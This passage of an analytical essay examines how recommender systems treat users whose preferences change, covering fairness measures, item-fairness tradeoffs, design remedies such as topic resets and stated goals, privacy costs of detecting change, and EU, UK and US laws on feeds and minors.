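Accuracy also doesn't measure users' effort. R could reach the same 45% hit rate by detecting changes itself or by relying on each changing user to press "Not interested" forty times. A fair comparison would count the actions and minutes required, and measure how upsetting the task was, since pressing a button on ten cooking videos is much less upsetting than untagging six years of photos from before a gender transition. Strict equality would be a poor aim here too, because a company could achieve it by making everyone fill in a long questionnaire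 every month.

### Do people who change have a claim in justice?

Ekstrand and colleagues list four ideas of fairness from research on distributing goods: rights that exist independently of the system, compensation for people who face greater burdens, reward for contribution, and fitness, which gives goods to whoever benefits most. Recommender systems mostly follow fitness, which favours S if every hit is equally valuable, whereas compensation favours R.

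One could object that people who change aren't a group in the way disabled people are, because nearly everyone changes at some point. If each person spent a tenth of their life changing, their lifetime hit rate would be 57% with S and 54% with R. Everyone would then have a selfish reason to prefer S, and nobody could complain of unfairness.

That argument relies on two unlikely assumptions, that a mistake matters no more during a crisis than at other times and that everyone's preferences change equally often. A person with frequent episodes of bipolar disorder might spend half her life with her preferences shifting, and the system's accuracy for her would be 45% with S and 50% with R. But the preferences of a man who takes up a new hobby every month also change, and it is hard to see what users with stable preferences owe him. The claim to better accuracy seems to depend more on illness,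 youth or loss, and on how much harm a mistake does, than on change itself.

People have a stronger claim to have a change respected once they have stated it. If a woman reports a miscarriage to a pregnancy app, the app can stop sending her updates without taking anything from other users. Designers can accept a duty to act on stated changes without deciding how many accurate recommendations users with stable preferences should give up.

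### When fairness to creators costs uncertain users

Services also have to consider the people whose work they recommend. If a system shows everyone their best match, many items may never reach anyone, so some designers guarantee each item a share of attention. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, NeurIPS 2024) shows how these guarantees can hurt the users a system has the least information about.

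Suppose a service has three films. Half of its known users value the thriller at 9, the documentary at 2 and the romance at 1, and the other half value them at 1, 2 and 9. A newcomer belongs to one of these groups, but the service doesn't know which, so it averages the two and estimates her values as 5, 2 and 5. The service has to find viewers for the documentary. A known user who is shown it gets 2/9, or 22%, of the value he would get from his favourite film. For the newcomer, the service estimates 2/5, or 40%. The algorithm therefore shows the documentary to her, although she too will get only 22%.

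Greenwood and colleagues prove that in a model of this kind, without item fairness, misjudging newcomers need not deprive the worst-off user of more than half of the benefit she could have had. With the strictest item guarantee, the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%, even though the algorithm is designed to make the worst-off user as well off as possible.

Their test with real data was less alarming. They built a prototype that recommends new research papers, repeatedly sampled 200 papers and 500 authors, and treated a tenth of the authors as unknown. On average, item fairness did not increase the loss in recommendation quality from being unknown, because those authors' recommendations were already poor. For authors in general, all but the strictest fairness guarantees made recommendations only slightly worse.

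The theorem is about new users, and Joan isn't one. The system assigns high confidence to a wrong estimate of her tastes, so it would treat her as a devoted wine lover and show the unpopular items to other users. But if she reset her feed, or if a better system assigned appropriately low confidence to its estimate, she would start to resemble a new user. A designer who wants both item fairness and quick recovery should probably exempt users from the item-fairness guarantee while estimates of their tastes are uncertain.

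### What designers could do

More exploration means giving more of the feed to material outside a person's known tastes. If Joan saw two running videos in every twenty instead of one, a system learning only from clicks would notice her new interest after 120 videos instead of 240. Steady users would enjoy less of their feed, however. If one of them enjoys 60% of the usual suggestions and 10% of the exploratory ones, the second exploratory video lowers the share he enjoys from 57.5% to 55%. Exploration can also have lasting side effects, as the sleep-reminder campaign did. A service should not explore topics that a person has rejected, such as betting videos for a recovering gambler.

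Deleting old data after a set period seems to sacrifice little performance, since two systems tested on Taobao gained almost nothing from longer histories. A limit based only on the number of items would be crude, though, because people use services at very different rates. Expiry suits people whose preferences have changed for good, but it could harm someone whose tastes fluctuate with her illness by erasing the record of what she likes when she is well. It also doesn't help people whose preferences conflict with each other.

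Asking the user works well when the change is large. Imagine 10,000 wine lovers, 100 of whom have lost interest, and a shop that asks "Do you still want wine suggestions?" after three choices in a row that aren't wine. If the chance of choosing wine fell from 0.9 to 0.1, a single check would lead the shop to question about 73 of the 100 and only 10 of the others. If it fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the shop would question 22 of those who had changed and about 630 of those who hadn't. The case for asking is stronger for AI assistants, because they do better when the user states a change. The wording matters, because "Have you stopped drinking?" asks for an explanation that the shop doesn't need.

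In the running-average example, a full reset would put Joan in the same position as a newcomer and spare her 14 choices. It would also delete the system's record of her interest in gardening. Clearing only one topic would avoid that loss, but neither kind of reset would give lasting help to someone in conflict.

Separate profiles could help people whose preferences differ by setting or state of health, and people who have told only some of their friends about a change. But each profile learns from only part of what a person does, so if she divides her time equally between two, each will take about twice as many days to adjust. She also has to remember to switch, which is hard for someone at the start of a manic episode. The test with sitcom characters showed that AI assistants are not yet good at keeping such contexts apart.

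Of these measures, only letting stated goals outrank clicks directly addresses conflict. If a woman asks for no dieting videos, the system should rank them low, however long she watches the ones that still appear. TikTok's "Not Interested" button already does something close to this, since it worked even for automated accounts that had watched the videos they rejected. The service may lose some engagement, about nine finished videos in every hundred in the calorie-counting example. A goal can also become outdated, so the service should occasionally ask whether it still holds and let her drop it, perhaps after a delay she chose.

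This last measure has the strongest evidence relative to the effort it takes, at least for people who know what they want to avoid. People whose preferences have changed without their noticing would benefit more from a system that explores a little and occasionally asks them what they want.

### The privacy cost of noticing

Some of these measures would work better if a service knew who was changing and why. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that searches about symptoms or clicks on addiction counselling can reveal very sensitive information, which services have a duty to protect. If a company inferred that Joan was trying to stop drinking, it could remove wine from her feed, but an alcohol advertiser could use the same inference to reach her when she was most likely to give in.

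The inference would also often be wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are in a crisis, and a detector finds 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 160 people correctly and 490 by mistake. About three quarters of the people it flags will not be in a crisis, but the company will hold a record suggesting that they are.

A service can avoid much of this by responding to the change without trying to find its cause. The three-choices rule uses only the purchases the shop already stores, and a button for clearing a topic requires no detection if everybody has it. Judging a system by its worst-served individuals, as Greenwood and colleagues do, doesn't require sorting people into groups either. Researchers studying whether people with depression get worse recommendations do need to know who has depression, but they can ask volunteers to donate their data, as in the eating-disorder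 studies.

Learning users' ages is harder to avoid, because a law that protects children applies only if the service knows who is a child. The EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, would require age checks. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026), the Commission has said people could use its age-verification app without anyone retaining their identity documents or biometric data.

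Critics quoted in LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* are less confident. The head of the European Consumer Organisation said that age verification raises serious privacy concerns of its own, and a technology lobby group warned that the data would be "an attractive target for cybercriminals". Australia's online safety regulator has also found that teenagers get around that country's age limit fairly easily. Even so, proof that someone is under 18 reveals much less about a user than a guess that she is depressed.

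### Laws that also protect adults

None of the main laws in Europe or the United States gives people a right to equally good recommendations after they change their minds, but some give people of any age ways to correct a system.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a rule about outdated preferences. Companies must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. People can have wrong data corrected, and in many cases can have data erased or object to its use. If someone objects to direct marketing, the company has to stop. Companies must also tell anyone they gave the data to about corrections and deletions, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. People need this protection when a pregnancy app has shared their details with advertisers. The UK has kept similar rights since leaving the EU.

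These rights are awkward to apply to tastes. After Joan stops drinking, the record that she bought Burgundy in January is still accurate, and although the conclusion that she likes wine is not, a company could argue that it is only a prediction. The company also normally has a month to answer her request, while a feedback button may work within a day. The GDPR also makes it harder to detect that people's preferences have changed, because companies usually need explicit consent to use data about health or religious belief.

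The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, deals with recommender systems more directly. Under Article 27, platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. If they offer more than one version of a feed, users must be able to switch easily. Article 38 requires the largest services, with at least 45 million users a month in the EU, to offer a version that isn't based on profiling. Joan could use that version to avoid recommendations based on her past wine drinking, but she would lose all other personalization too. Neither article requires a platform to let her clear just one topic.

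The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, takes more account of changed circumstances than any other proposal. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which defined vulnerable consumers by infirmity, age or credulity. The new text adds people whose judgment is impaired by a grave misfortune or circumstance (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances.

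A recent bereavement might well meet this test. Leaving a church or giving up meat probably wouldn't, unless it came with severe distress. The wording protects people because they are vulnerable, and many people who change their minds aren't vulnerable.

The specific protections for vulnerable adults are also patchy. A company could not use profiling to charge them personalized prices in a way likely to cause harm if it knew with reasonable certainty that they were vulnerable. It would have no duty to collect extra data to find out, which limits surveillance but also leaves a company that knows little about its customers with little to comply with. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, a critique on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Meineck (2026) objects that the ban on selling loot boxes (paid random rewards in video games) covers only minors. An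 adult with a gambling problem could ask to have them switched off.

The proposal would stop companies from using health, belief or other especially sensitive data to target advertisements at anyone. An interest in wine probably isn't health data, so companies could still use Joan's old tags to show her alcohol advertisements. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, the proposal's article on advertising doesn't include one.

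Other parts of the proposal would help people whether or not they counted as vulnerable. It would ban ten manipulative designs outright, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A shop that kept asking Joan to restart her wine subscription might break that rule. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. But for autoplay, endless scrolling and similar features, companies would mostly just have to let users turn them off.

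Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that this leaves too much of the work to users and could turn into another round of cookie banners. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Of the respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted people to opt in. The default matters a great deal for someone who is conflicted about using these features, because if they start on, she has to find the switch and then resist turning them back on during a bad evening.

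The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal. It would not apply until a year after it enters into force, so it can't help anyone before the end of 2027.

### Laws that protect only by age

Children have more protection from feeds based on their behaviour. Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, and bans advertising to them based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain of their age. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, calls the general duty to protect minors very vague. The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 to make it more concrete. They advise platforms to rely more on what minors say they want than on how they behave, and to let them reset their feeds completely. Both would help a teenager whose tastes had changed, but the guidelines aren't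 binding.

The KIDS Act would turn some of this advice into law. LaCasse reports that it would ban feeds based on profiling for under-18s. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes the rule as a ban on implicit engagement signals, such as how long a child watches a video. Children under 13 could not use social media, and those aged 13 and 14 could use only limited accounts linked to a parent's. AI companions and chatbots would be off by default for minors. The largest platforms would have to show that their services were safe, instead of regulators having to prove harm first. Parliament and the governments must also still approve this proposal.

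The UK data protection regulator's Children's Code, which has applied since 2021, requires services to keep profiling off by default for under-18s unless they have a compelling reason not to. Since July 2025, codes from Ofcom, the communications regulator, have called on services with risky recommender systems to keep material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. The codes also call on large services with such systems to let children reject recommendations. The British government has since announced a ban on social media for under-16s.

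The United States has no equivalent federal law, but California and New York both passed laws in 2024 against what they call addictive feeds. Services may not build a minor's feed from data about the child or the child's device without a parent's consent, though children can still search and follow accounts. California's rule covers only users a service knows to be minors until January 2027, when services must begin taking reasonable steps to establish that a user is an adult. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Technology companies have challenged California's law, but a federal appeals court left most of it standing in September 2025.

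None of these laws mentions changing tastes, but they may do more to help children whose tastes change than anything written for adults does. A feed that ignores past viewing can't act on an outdated preference. It also can't use the data that gave young listeners better music recommendations than adults in several studies, so children with steady tastes may get worse recommendations. A rule that allowed feeds to use stated interests but not watching time would put them at less of a disadvantage.

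Protection by age also ends abruptly. When a girl with an eating disorder turns eighteen, a service that had ignored how long she watched dieting videos could start using that to choose what she sees. Of the rules in force, only one clause of the GDPR is written for people who have grown out of something. It gives them a specific ground for erasing data that an online service collected from them as children, even if they agreed to it at the time. But they have to know about the clause and ask each service separately.
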